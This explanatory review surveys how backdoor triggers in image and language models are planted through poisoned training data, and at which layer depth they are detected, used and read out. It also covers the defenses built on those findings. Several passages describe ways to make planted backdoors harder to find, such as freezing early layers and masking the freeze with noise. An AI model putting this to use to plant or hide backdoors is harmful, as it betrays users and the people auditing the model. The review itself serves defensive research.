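# The layer depth at which backdoored neural networks recognize their triggers

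## Backdoors, triggers and three meanings of "recognized at a layer"

A backdoored neural network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a slight bend in an image, a nonsense word or a style of writing. Some researchers call these networks "trojaned" instead of "backdoored".

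A neural network computes its output in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A backdoor's trigger must affect this computation at some point, and researchers have tried to measure where, with results ranging from the first few layers to the last ones. The location matters in practice because anyone who wants to remove a backdoor must choose which layers to change. The results differ partly because the networks and triggers differ, and partly because the word "recognize" covers at least three different events.

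### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Suppose an image classifier sorts photographs into ten classes, including dog, cat, ship and truck, and its training set holds 50,000 labeled photographs. An attacker with access to the set picks 5,000 photographs that do not show dogs, paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to "dog". Whoever trains the network then proceeds as usual. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on all 50,000 photographs, and the altered ones have little in common except the square. The trained network classifies ordinary photographs by their content, but it labels almost any photograph with a white square in that corner "dog".

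*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this kind of attack, aimed at people who pay someone else to train a network and people who download a trained one. The paper explains the attack with a hypothetical design in which one network classifies the image, a second checks for the trigger, and a final merging layer outputs the attacker's answer whenever the second network detects the trigger. A real attacker cannot add these extra parts because the user has already fixed the architecture, so the poisoned data must train a single network to do all of this. The question of depth is where in that network's layers the checking and merging happen.

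The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 10%. The attacker can also alter only the images and leave the labels correct, or edit the weights of a trained network directly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many variants of both. Attackers still usually change the labels and use a single target class.

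Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the probability that the network labels an ordinary test input correctly, Pr[f(x) = y], where f is the network, x the input and y its true label. The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that the network gives the attacker's chosen label to an input with the trigger added, Pr[f(T(x)) = target], where T is the operation that adds the trigger. A successful attack keeps clean accuracy close to that of a network without a backdoor and pushes the ASR towards 100%.

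The choice of test inputs affects the ASR slightly. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes it only on inputs outside the target class. If the test set above had 1,000 dogs among 10,000 photographs and the dogs stayed in, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%.

A backdoor can be planted with very few poisoned examples. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reached an ASR above 90% by adding about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000, without using any knowledge of the network. Studies of the inside of backdoored networks can use more poison. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), the poisoning rate varies between 5% and 50%. Each backdoored network in that paper has a clean twin with the same architecture, training settings and random seed, trained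 on the same data without the poison, so any systematic difference between the two comes from the poisoned examples.

### The triggers

The white square is a static patch, meaning the same few pixels appear in the same place every time. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel and a small pixel pattern on handwritten digits, and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on stop signs. "BadNets" has since become the name for any attack of this type.

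The attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which later studies call TrojanNN, uses a more carefully engineered patch. The attacker starts with a trained network and doesn't need its training data. They choose a shape for the patch, such as a company logo, and a neuron in an inner layer that pixels inside the shape can influence. Optimization adjusts those pixels until the neuron responds strongly; in one illustration, its value rises from 0.1 to 10. The attacker then retrains only the layers between that neuron and the output, so that strong activation of the neuron produces the target output. The choice of neuron therefore gives the attacker some control over the depth of the backdoor.

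Chen and colleagues instead mixed a faint picture into the whole image. Each new pixel is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original pixel, k the matching pixel of the added picture and α the blend ratio. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. The attack is called Blended, and its best-known pattern is a Hello Kitty cartoon. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) uses it as the representative example of a trigger that covers the entire image. Other papers use the name for smaller triggers. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, blended a white square into one corner, and the version in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* is also a faint corner patch. Comparing depths across studies therefore requires checking which version of Blended each one used.

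WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image rather than adding anything to it. The attacker lays a coarse grid over the image (4 by 4 points in the main experiments), shifts each grid point by a small random amount, and interpolates between the points to get a smooth field of shifts for all pixels. The same field is then used for every image. When Nguyen and Tran trained networks in the ordinary way, the networks learned pixel-level artifacts rather than the warp itself. They therefore added training images with a randomly disturbed version of the warp and the correct label, which forces the network to respond only to the exact warp. A network may thus recognize a different feature from the one the attacker designed.

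Some triggers use a pattern that changes from image to image. Li and colleagues trained an encoder to hide a short string in a photograph as faint noise that depends on the photograph, an attack known as SSBA or ISSBA. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses a generator network to produce a separate pattern for each image. Training includes images that carry another image's pattern but keep their correct label, so a pattern that works on one photograph should fail on another. The network therefore has to relate the pattern to the picture around it, not just detect a fixed shape.

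*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses reduced color depth as its trigger. The attack, named for "bit-per-pixel", cuts an image from the usual 8 bits per channel (256 levels) to 5 bits (32 levels) by default. A pixel value of 100, for example, moves to the nearest remaining level, about 99. Dithering, a standard technique, then spreads the rounding errors over neighboring pixels so that no visible bands appear.

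Text triggers cover a similar range. The simplest is a rare, meaningless word such as "cf" or "bb" somewhere in the input. The next simplest is a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie" in a film review. To make the trigger harder to spot, Qi and colleagues used a sentence structure in *Hidden Killer*. A paraphrasing program rewrites the input to open with a subordinate clause, so "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

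Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote the input in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They considered style more abstract than an inserted word, and they added a second training objective, distinguishing poisoned from normal text, to make sure the network learned the style. Researchers still test these kinds of triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests rare-word, fixed-phrase and sentence-structure triggers, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes sentence-structure and style triggers.

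All of these triggers fall into four groups. A local trigger occupies a small part of the input. A global trigger changes all or most of it. A semantic trigger is something a person would name as part of the content, such as glasses on a face. A style trigger changes how a text is worded without changing its meaning.

| Trigger | What the attacker does | Same for every input? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
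| BadNets | stamps a small patch | yes | local |
| TrojanNN | stamps a patch tuned to excite chosen neurons | yes | local |
| Blended | mixes in a faint picture | yes | global (local if the picture is only a patch) |
| WaNet | bends the image slightly | same bend, different pixel changes | global |
| SSBA/ISSBA | adds faint noise that encodes a string | no | global |
| Input-aware | adds a pattern generated from the image | no | local or global, depending on the area it covers |
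| BPP | reduces the number of color levels | same rule, different pixel changes | global |
| Glasses or another object | puts the object in the scene | same object, different views | semantic |
| Rare word, fixed sentence | inserts it into the text | yes | local |
| Sentence structure | paraphrases to fit a template | same template, different words | style |
| Writing style | rewrites in the chosen style | same style, different words | style |

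Trigger categories can overlap. A pair of glasses is a semantic trigger to a person but a patch of pixels to a network, and Abbasi and colleagues list eyewear as both a semantic and a patch trigger.

### Layers and relative depth

In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear function: a_i = φ(w_i·a_(i−1) + b_i), where a_0 is the input. The numbers a_i are the activations of layer i, and later layers receive no other information about the input.

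In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, each neuron takes its input from a small window of the previous layer. Many neurons share one set of weights, called a filter, which detects the same local shape everywhere in the image. Neurons in deeper layers cover more of the image. In the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, a neuron in the first convolutional layer covers 5 by 5 pixels, and one in the second covers 14 by 14, half the width of the image. A single first-layer neuron can therefore cover a trigger that is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, but not one that bends the whole picture. This is one reason to expect that the depth of recognition depends on the trigger.

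A transformer, the design behind current language models and many image models, cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small square tiles in an image, and turns each token into a vector. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (a small ordinary network), which works on each token separately. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. Vision transformers usually have an extra token, called [CLS], which corresponds to no tile. It gathers information from the whole image, and the network makes its prediction from this token's final value.

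Location in a transformer therefore has two coordinates, the layer and the token. The white square enters at the token for the lower right corner. Even if that token encodes the square clearly, the square cannot affect the prediction until attention carries information about it to the [CLS] token, directly or through other tokens.

Researchers compare networks of different sizes by dividing a layer's number by the total number of layers. Layer 5 of 32 has a relative depth of about 16%, close to that of layer 2 of 12. This measure is crude because equal percentages do not mean equal amounts of processing. For example, one attention layer can connect opposite corners of an image, which takes a convolutional network many layers. The percentage also depends on whether a study counts layers from zero or one, especially in small networks.

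### Three events called recognition

Suppose that a photograph of a ship, with the white square in its corner, goes into the backdoored classifier and comes out as "dog".

At some layer the trigger is decodable, meaning that a separate classifier trained on that layer's activations can tell images with the square from images without it. This shows only that the information is available. A white square can be decodable very early, since it is already visible in the raw pixels.

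Trigger information is causally used at a layer if changing it there changes whether the backdoor fires. For example, if removing information about the square from the activations at that layer makes the network classify the image as "ship" again, the layer meets this definition. In a broad sense every layer does, because erasing the square from the input pixels also restores the "ship" label. The informative experiments make narrow changes, such as to one token, one component or one direction in the activations, and test at which depth such a change is enough to affect whether the backdoor fires.

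The readout is the step at which the network turns trigger information into the attacker's output. Before this step, the activations can strongly indicate the square while "ship" still scores higher than "dog", but afterward "dog" scores higher. In the hypothetical design of Gu and colleagues, the merging layer performs the readout, not the detector.

The three events can happen at the same layer or at layers far apart. In a 12-layer network, for example, the square might be decodable from layer 1, attention might copy a sign of it to the [CLS] token in layer 6, and "dog" might overtake "ship" in layer 11. Three researchers could report three different depths for this backdoor without contradicting each other, because each measured a different event.

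### The measuring methods

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays frozen. If it separates triggered from clean inputs outside its training data, the trigger is decodable at that layer, though the network may not use this information.

In an ablation, the researcher removes or neutralizes part of the network, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the activations, and checks whether the ASR falls. To ablate a direction r of length one, Karayalçin and colleagues replace each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r·rᵀ·W, so that these matrices can no longer write anything along r. A fall in the ASR is evidence of causal use, unless the damage is so broad that it would have disrupted any behavior.

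Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. A researcher might run the network on the ship image with and without the square, copy the clean activation of one token at one layer into the triggered run, and check whether the answer returns to "ship". Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the network causally uses trigger information, although the results can depend on the chosen pair of inputs.

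Steering adds a direction to the activations at a layer to switch the backdoor on, or subtracts it to switch the backdoor off. Karayalçin and colleagues compute the direction from pairs of images with and without the trigger, by averaging the difference between their activations at that layer. If adding the direction to the activations for a clean image of a ship makes the network predict "dog", the later layers respond to it as they would to the trigger, provided the change is small enough to keep the activations within their normal range.

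A similarity score measures how alike two sets of activations are, such as those of a backdoored network and its clean twin on the same images. A common one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), takes the similarities between inputs within each set, compares them across the two sets, and gives a number between 0 and 1. A drop at some layer shows that the two sets differ there, but the difference may be unrelated to the backdoor firing.

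## The view that triggers are recognized in the early layers

The argument for early recognition is that detecting a trigger is much simpler than the network's main task. A film review classifier has to combine words to tell that "not bad at all" is praise and "not at all good" isn't, but it can detect a trigger such as the nonsense word "bb" from a single token. During training, the trigger alone predicts the label of every poisoned example, so the network can fit these examples using any layer that represents the trigger. The earliest layers already represent single words and small patterns.

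Independent studies of BERT, a language model from 2018, found that its lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, its lower and middle layers represent syntax, and its higher layers represent meaning. A trigger that is a word, a phrase or a sentence structure should therefore be recognizable several layers before the sentiment of the text.

### Probes on the lower layers

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT. They used SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They poisoned 5% of the training sentences, either inserting "bb" or rewriting them in the style of the Bible, and gave the altered sentences the attacker's label.

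They then froze RoBERTa and trained a separate probe on the output of each layer to predict the labels in the poisoned training set. Each probe consisted of one transformer layer and a final classification layer. It had to learn sentiment for the clean sentences and the trigger for the poisoned ones.

At layers 0 to 4, the probes had a very low loss (prediction error) on poisoned sentences with either trigger, while their loss on clean sentences was much higher. When the trigger was "bb", the probes on layers 1 and 4 had fitted the poisoned sentences after about 300 training steps. In a plot of the layer 1 probe's activations, the poisoned sentences formed a separate cluster, while positive and negative clean sentences were mixed together. The poisoned sentences also clustered separately at all the higher layers. Since the trigger was easy to find at every layer, depth mainly affected how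 well a probe could do the sentiment task.

The frozen RoBERTa had no backdoor, so these probes show only what information a backdoor could use. Each probe also added its own transformer layer, so success at layer 1 means that about two layers of processing are enough. The extra layer hardly matters for a single-word trigger, but it could matter for a style trigger, which a network has to recognize from many words.

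Tang and colleagues also found evidence that triggers are not always easier to learn than the task. Image networks trained from scratch tend to learn poisoned examples before clean ones, so a defense called ABL treats the examples a network learns first as suspect. When Tang and colleagues applied ABL to pretrained language models, at most 16% of the examples it singled out were poisoned, and the ASR stayed between 67% and 91%. They suggest that the top layers of a pretrained model already contain so much information about meaning that sentiment is easier to learn there than the trigger. Whether a trigger is simpler than the task thus depends on the features available, and in a pretrained language model the trigger is simpler in the lower layers.

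### A defense built on the difference

Tang and colleagues used this difference to build a defense for people who must train on data they do not trust. They attach a small extra classifier, the honeypot, to the output of layer 1 and let it learn the backdoor. They then use its predictions to decide which examples to keep out of the main network's training.

The honeypot has the same design as the probes. Its training uses a loss that favors easy examples, the generalized cross-entropy:

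L = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the honeypot gives to the example's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches the usual cross-entropy, −log p. Each example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the multiplier is about 0.95 for an example with p = 0.9 and about 0.32 for one with p = 0.1. Examples whose labels the honeypot already predicts well therefore dominate its training, and at layer 1 most of those are poisoned.

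The honeypot first trains for one pass through the data. The main network, or task classifier, then starts training, and for each example x the method computes a ratio:

W(x) = (honeypot's loss on x) / (task classifier's average loss over the last 100 steps)

The main network trains on an example only if W(x) is above a threshold c, which Tang and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose the task classifier's average loss is 0.6. If the honeypot has a loss of 0.01 on a poisoned review, the ratio W(x) is about 0.02, so the main network does not train on that review. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.5 has a ratio of about 0.83, so the main network does train on it. As the task classifier improves on clean reviews, its average loss falls, which raises the ratios of clean reviews further, while those of poisoned reviews remain low. After training, the defender discards the honeypot.

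The method's warm-up length and threshold need tuning. With a warm-up of only 200 steps on SST-2, the honeypot had not learned the trigger and the ASR stayed at 100%, but after 400 steps the ASR was below 9%. A threshold of 0.05 let through enough poisoned examples to raise the ASR to about 35%, and a threshold of 0.8 excluded so many clean examples that accuracy fell to 67%.

With the standard settings, the results on SST-2 with RoBERTa-base depended strongly on the type of trigger. The table compares these results with those of moderate fitting, which limits how much and how long the network can learn and was the best of the five earlier defenses compared.

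| Trigger | ASR without defense | ASR with moderate fitting | ASR with honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100% | 16% | 7% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 52% | 8% |
| Bible style | 100% | 61% | 21% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 59% | 23% |

Clean accuracy fell by only about one or two percentage points, to around 93%. A classifier with that accuracy gets roughly 7% of reviews wrong anyway, so almost nothing of the backdoor remains for inserted words and sentences. Some of it seems to remain for style and sentence structure, although rewriting a review can also make its sentiment less clear and cause errors unrelated to the backdoor. The same gap appeared in all four models and three datasets, with an ASR of 4% to 13% for inserted text and 18% to 30% for style and structure.

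Tang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defense by making poisoned examples harder for the honeypot to learn. They used fewer poisoned examples, kept the correct labels on half of them, or trained on only three words of a trigger sentence. Combining all three changes raised the attack success rate to 25%.

The most direct test of depth moved the honeypot to different layers. With word triggers on SST-2 and another set of film reviews, the attack success rate was below 10% when the honeypot was at any layer from 0 to 3, and it rose noticeably from layer 4 to layer 6. This is probably because sentiment becomes easier to read at layer 4, an explanation close to the one Tang and colleagues give. The honeypot then begins to fit clean reviews as well, and its loss no longer separates them from poisoned ones. The trigger does not become harder to detect at layer 4, since the probes could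 find it at every layer. The test thus locates the depth at which sentiment becomes about as easy to read as the trigger. It used only word triggers, so it does not locate that depth for style triggers.

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) proposes a defense that also assumes the early layers recognize triggers. It uses the first several layers of a transformer as a "trigger-only model" and trains them alongside the full network. The method combines their predictions during training so that the shallow model captures the link between trigger and label, which makes the full network less likely to learn it.

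### Early MLPs and word embeddings in GPT-2

A defense that works on shallow features does not prove that an undefended network uses them. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) looked for the parts of a model that a backdoor depends on once it has been trained in. They began with three-layer toy models trained on strings of positive words and strings of negative words. In the poisoned strings, the word "love" switched the sequence from positive to negative. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, on passages from books. They poisoned 3% of the passages so that a three-word phrase such as "albert and james" led to a toxic sentence.

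For GPT-2, they measure success by the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that the model's output is toxic, rather than by the usual ASR. This average was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without, which makes the backdoor weak compared with those that succeed nearly every time.

Their main method was mean ablation. They replaced the output of one attention part or one MLP with its average over inputs without the trigger, and measured how far the success rate fell. In the toy models, doing this to any of the three MLPs removed the backdoor completely. In GPT-2 Medium, the effects were partial and mostly in the first six layers:

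| Ablated layer (of 24) | Success rate, attention ablated | Success rate, MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| none | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Ablating modules in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. Ablating the first MLP brought the rate to zero, but the model also stopped producing coherent language, so this result is not good evidence. Among the other MLPs, those in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 mattered most, at relative depths of about 8% to 25%. No single one was essential, and ablating those in layers 2 and 3 together only lowered the rate to 0.12.

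Lamparth and Reuel next tried to rebuild what they had removed. They collected a module's outputs, found the few directions a_i along which these outputs varied most, and replaced the whole module with a simple formula:

f(h) = Σ σ_i (a_i · h) a_i

Here h is the vector entering the module, and the σ_i are scaling factors that the researchers choose. In a toy model, replacing the first MLP with a single direction restored the backdoor to its original strength, and changing σ weakened or strengthened it. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing each of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with two directions brought the success rate back up from 0.12 to 0.19, while other scaling factors lowered it to 0.07. These early modules therefore affect the backdoor, though in GPT-2 Medium the replacement recovered less than half of what ablation had removed.

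The word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, also played a part. In a toy model, inputs with the trigger word "love" formed their own cluster after the first layer, even though "love" is also an ordinary positive word. Lamparth and Reuel then tried to build a backdoor by hand in a clean GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the two early MLPs gave a success rate of 0.03, which rose to 0.06 when they also overwrote 40% of the trigger tokens' embedding weights with those of a curse word. Both rates are very small, but the increase is consistent with the embeddings playing a part.

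A later experiment on BERT suggests that the embeddings matter even more. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) examines the five bottom layers of models with word and sentence-structure backdoors. In each layer, it sets to zero the parameters that changed more than average during backdoor training. Only the changes in the word embeddings were strongly linked to the backdoor. For these attacks, "early" may mean before the first transformer layer.

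The last experiment by Lamparth and Reuel fits the early view less well. They froze some modules during fine-tuning so the poisoned data could not change them. Freezing the embeddings and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 cut the success rate from 0.29 to 0.10. But freezing only the MLP of layer 2 or layer 13 cut it to 0.14, and freezing only the MLP of layer 16 or layer 22 cut it to 0.12. If the backdoor had to form in the early layers, freezing a late MLP should have done much less. Lamparth and Reuel argue that freezing changes the course of training, so the backdoor may form elsewhere. This backdoor would then usually form in early layers but could also form in later ones. They also caution that stronger backdoors and larger models might work differently.

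### Latin phrases in the Gaperon models

Larger models with much more reliable backdoors became available in 2025. *Gaperon* (2025) introduces a family of English-French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, in which its developers planted harmless backdoors. One phrase of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The developers scattered 25,600 poisoned texts for each phrase through the trillions of tokens of pretraining data, and each text appeared only once. When triggered, the smallest model switches language about 90% of the time, and the two larger ones at least 98% of the time.

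In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find where these models process the phrases. For each real trigger, they made ten fake ones, also in Latin, with the same number of tokens in each word. Comparing the real triggers with the fake ones cancels out any reaction a model might have to odd Latin phrases in English text.

Each test input consisted of an English passage, then a real or fake trigger, then a continuation in French or German. The researchers patched the activation a of one component l from the run with the real trigger, x, into the run with the fake one, x̃, and measured the change in the model's prediction:

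Δ_l = log p(y | x̃, a_l(x̃) ← a_l(x)) − log p(y | x̃)

Here y is the first token of the continuation, and the arrow stands for the replacement. If copying one activation raises the probability of the correct French token from 1% to 50%, Δ is log 50, or about 3.9. A Δ near zero means that the component holds little information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one, or that the later layers don't use it.

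Lasnier and colleagues did this for every layer and every token of the trigger. In most cases, the copied activation began to have a strong effect at the trigger's last token after only a few layers. By then the model had combined the words into a signal at that position. This happened at relative depths between 7.5% and 25% across the models and languages, and between 7.5% and 12.5% in the 8B model, or roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) later placed this step slightly deeper in the same model, at layers 3 to 7.

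In the 24B model, the signal formed within the first 4 to 7 layers, although the network is deeper. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that recognition may take a roughly fixed number of layers regardless of network size. If so, the same process would appear at a smaller percentage of total depth in a larger model, and these percentages would not be comparable between models of different sizes.

The German trigger in the smallest model is an exception. Its signal first appears at a token in the middle of the phrase and reaches the last token only around layer 12. Lasnier and colleagues think an attention head may be copying it from one position to the other. (Attention heads are units that work in parallel within a layer to move information between tokens.) The model has therefore processed part of the trigger long before the result reaches the last token, where it predicts the next word, so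 a researcher who looked only at that token would conclude that the model recognizes the trigger late.

The study's main result, on attention heads, points to the upper layers. Lasnier and colleagues patched heads one at a time and listed the ten with the largest effect for each trigger. They made a second list, of the heads that normally signal which language to write, by comparing French or German passages with English ones, all without triggers. The Jaccard index of the lists (the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one) ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Chance would give less than 0.01.

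The backdoor thus reuses heads that the model ordinarily uses to choose a language, and most of these shared heads are late in the network. In the 8B model, the heads that stand out for French are in layers 27 and 30. The name "trigger heads" is a little misleading, because such a head may carry the decision to write French without having detected the Latin phrase. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) later found a similar split among finer-grained features of the same models, many of which detect the trigger but do not control the language. The Gaperon results therefore support early recognition only if recognition means forming the signal rather than reading it out.

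### Early signals without an essential early layer

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in the early layers' weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusually strongly the early-layer difference acts on it, compared with several clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models.

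Fine-tuning leaves a mark of the trigger in the early weights, but the backdoor does not depend on it. When Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In ablations of a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. Khilar concludes that the mechanism is shallow and redundant, with several early layers able to do the same job.

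An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the early layers. Khilar froze these layers in eight models while planting the backdoor, then added random noise to their weights to disguise the freezing. The ASR was 1.00 in all eight. This probably worked because the early layers of any pretrained language model already distinguish "ledger" from other words, so later layers can learn to react to it without changes to the early ones. This would also explain why freezing early MLPs only weakened the backdoor in GPT-2. The result fits the view that trigger information is available early, but it means that the weights that make up a backdoor can be in later layers.

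### Fixed tokens and the case of style

Most of this evidence comes from text, and most of the triggers are fixed tokens ("bb", "albert and james", the Latin phrases, "Quartz ledger:"). These are the most favorable cases for the early view, because a fixed word has its own vector before the first layer, and a fixed phrase requires only a few attention steps to combine its words. A writing style is a much harder test because no single token identifies it.

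Tang and colleagues argue in reply that every existing text trigger, however subtle, inevitably leaves many traces in the words, phrases or syntax, which the lower layers represent. A program that rewrites a film review in the style of the Bible tends to use words such as "thou" and "unto", and one that forces every sentence into the same template produces many that open with "when" or "if". A network can learn to count such signs without recognizing the style itself. Their probes support this for Bible style, which they could detect using only layers 0 to 4.

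The reply is weaker for causal use. The honeypot at layer 1 left the attack success rate about three times as high for triggers based on style or sentence structure as for inserted text, as expected if shallow features catch most of the style and structure triggers but not all. Lamparth and Reuel, Lasnier and colleagues, and Khilar intervened only on backdoors triggered by fixed words or phrases.

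The evidence for the early view is even more limited for images. Tang and colleagues repeated their probes on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 13 convolutional layers, using a faint white square and a faint black line as triggers. The lower layers were again enough to detect both, and a honeypot after the first pooling step, at layer 2, cut the ASR from 100% to 9% for the square and 11% for the line. Both triggers are small shapes in a fixed place, similar to a fixed word in text. Tang and colleagues left more advanced image triggers to future work.

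## The view that triggers take effect only in the late layers

Tang and colleagues could detect a faint white square after only two layers of VGG-16. Four years earlier, another team had tested a similar square in the same type of network, but measured which class the activations at each depth indicated. Well past the middle of the network, the activations still indicated the class of the object in the photograph.

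The late view rests on this kind of measurement. On this view, trigger information may be present early but has little effect until the last layers. One reason to expect this in an image classifier is that early layers represent edges and textures, which deeper layers combine into objects. Layer 2 therefore has no representation of dogs that a trigger could activate. Training also usually penalizes only the network's final answer, so the trigger doesn't need to take effect earlier.

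### Internal classifiers in VGG-16

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) mainly studied a problem they call overthinking. An image network often has enough information for the correct answer long before its last layer. The remaining layers then waste computation and sometimes turn the correct answer into a wrong one.

Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers to layers inside a trained network. Each classifier pools a layer's output down to at most 4 by 4 values per filter, then predicts the class with a single fully connected layer. They froze the network and trained only the classifiers, so the network's own predictions stayed the same. They placed the classifiers where the network has done about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. These percentages only approximate relative depth, because some layers need more computation than others.

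They then examined a backdoored VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A white square in the lower right corner made the network answer "dog". Clean accuracy was 92%, and 98% of the triggered images came out as dogs. The internal classifiers gave a different picture:

| Classifier | Computation done | Correct answers on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
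| fourth internal | about 60% | 87% |
| fifth internal | about 75% | 76% |
| sixth internal | about 90% | 38% |
| network's output | 100% | 12% |

The attack almost never succeeded before the fourth classifier, and most of the change came after the fifth. The last 12% are probably mostly real dogs, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10 and for which "dog" is the correct answer. This would also explain why the 98% and the 12% add up to more than 100%.

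Only about 4% of clean CIFAR-10 images show this harmful kind of overthinking, in which an internal classifier is right but the final output is wrong. The backdoor causes it in most triggered images.

The result depends on what the internal classifiers learned. They seem to have learned to identify objects, and such a classifier can miss a trigger signal that doesn't yet resemble any class. Language classifiers similarly missed the Latin trigger in the middle layers of the Gaperon model that Kulumba and colleagues studied.

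Kaya and colleagues also tested an early-exit scheme that lets the network skip its last layers. The network stops at the first internal classifier that gives some class a probability above a threshold. If no classifier is that confident, the network outputs the most confident of all its predictions. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy on triggered images rose from 12% to 84%, and the share classified as dogs fell from 98% to 17%. If a tenth of the images really were dogs, about half of those remaining dog classifications were correct.

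This is stronger evidence than the table because it comes from changing the computation, not just observing it. For most of these images, the backdoor needs the last layers to succeed. Early exits also need not reduce accuracy much. In an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, exits that at least halved the average computation lowered accuracy only from 93.1% to 92.8%.

These results all come from one network with one patch trigger. An attacker who expects a network to use early exits can also evade them by poisoning its shallow layers, as *Mind Your Heart* (2022) shows.

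### The critical layer

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) found a similar late switch with more triggers and without training any classifiers in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*. They wanted a filter that rejects triggered images sent to a deployed network. Most earlier filters examined the layer just before the final fully connected layers. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes, triggered and clean images were not clearly separated at that layer, so Jebreel and colleagues compared them at every layer.

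Their measure starts from clean images of the target class, such as dogs. If a_i^l stands for the activations of layer l on image i, the centroid of the class at that layer is the average over n clean images:

c^l = (1/n) Σ a_i^l

For any other image j, they compute the cosine similarity between its activations and this centroid:

s_j^l = (a_j^l · c^l) / (‖a_j^l‖ ‖c^l‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Jebreel and colleagues averaged it separately over clean images of dogs and over triggered images that the network classified as dogs, and tracked both averages through the layers.

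They did this for six attacks: BadNets, Blended (here with random noise at a 10% blend ratio), WaNet, ISSBA, the input-aware attack and a label-consistent attack. The label-consistent attack slightly distorts images that already belong to the target class and adds the trigger only to those, so no label looks wrong. The networks were ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, both convolutional, and each was trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB. If each convolutional block counts as one layer, ResNet-18 has 10 layers and MobileNetV2 has 19.

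In nearly every case, the gap between the two averages grew with depth and then shrank. In the second half of the network, the clean dog images moved towards their centroid while the triggered images stayed away from it. A little later, the triggered images moved towards it too. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the widest gap the critical layer. With BadNets in MobileNetV2, the gap had largely closed by layer 17, the last layer before the classifier and the one that earlier filters examined.

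A defender can't measure this gap without triggered images, so Jebreel and colleagues estimate its location from clean images alone. For each layer in the second half of the network, they compute how much the average similarity of clean images to their centroid rises from the previous layer. They call the layer with the largest rise the layer of interest. Suppose the averages for layers 5 to 10 are 0.60, 0.63, 0.68, 0.75, 0.93 and 0.96. The largest rise is 0.18, from layer 8 to layer 9, so layer 9 is the layer of interest.

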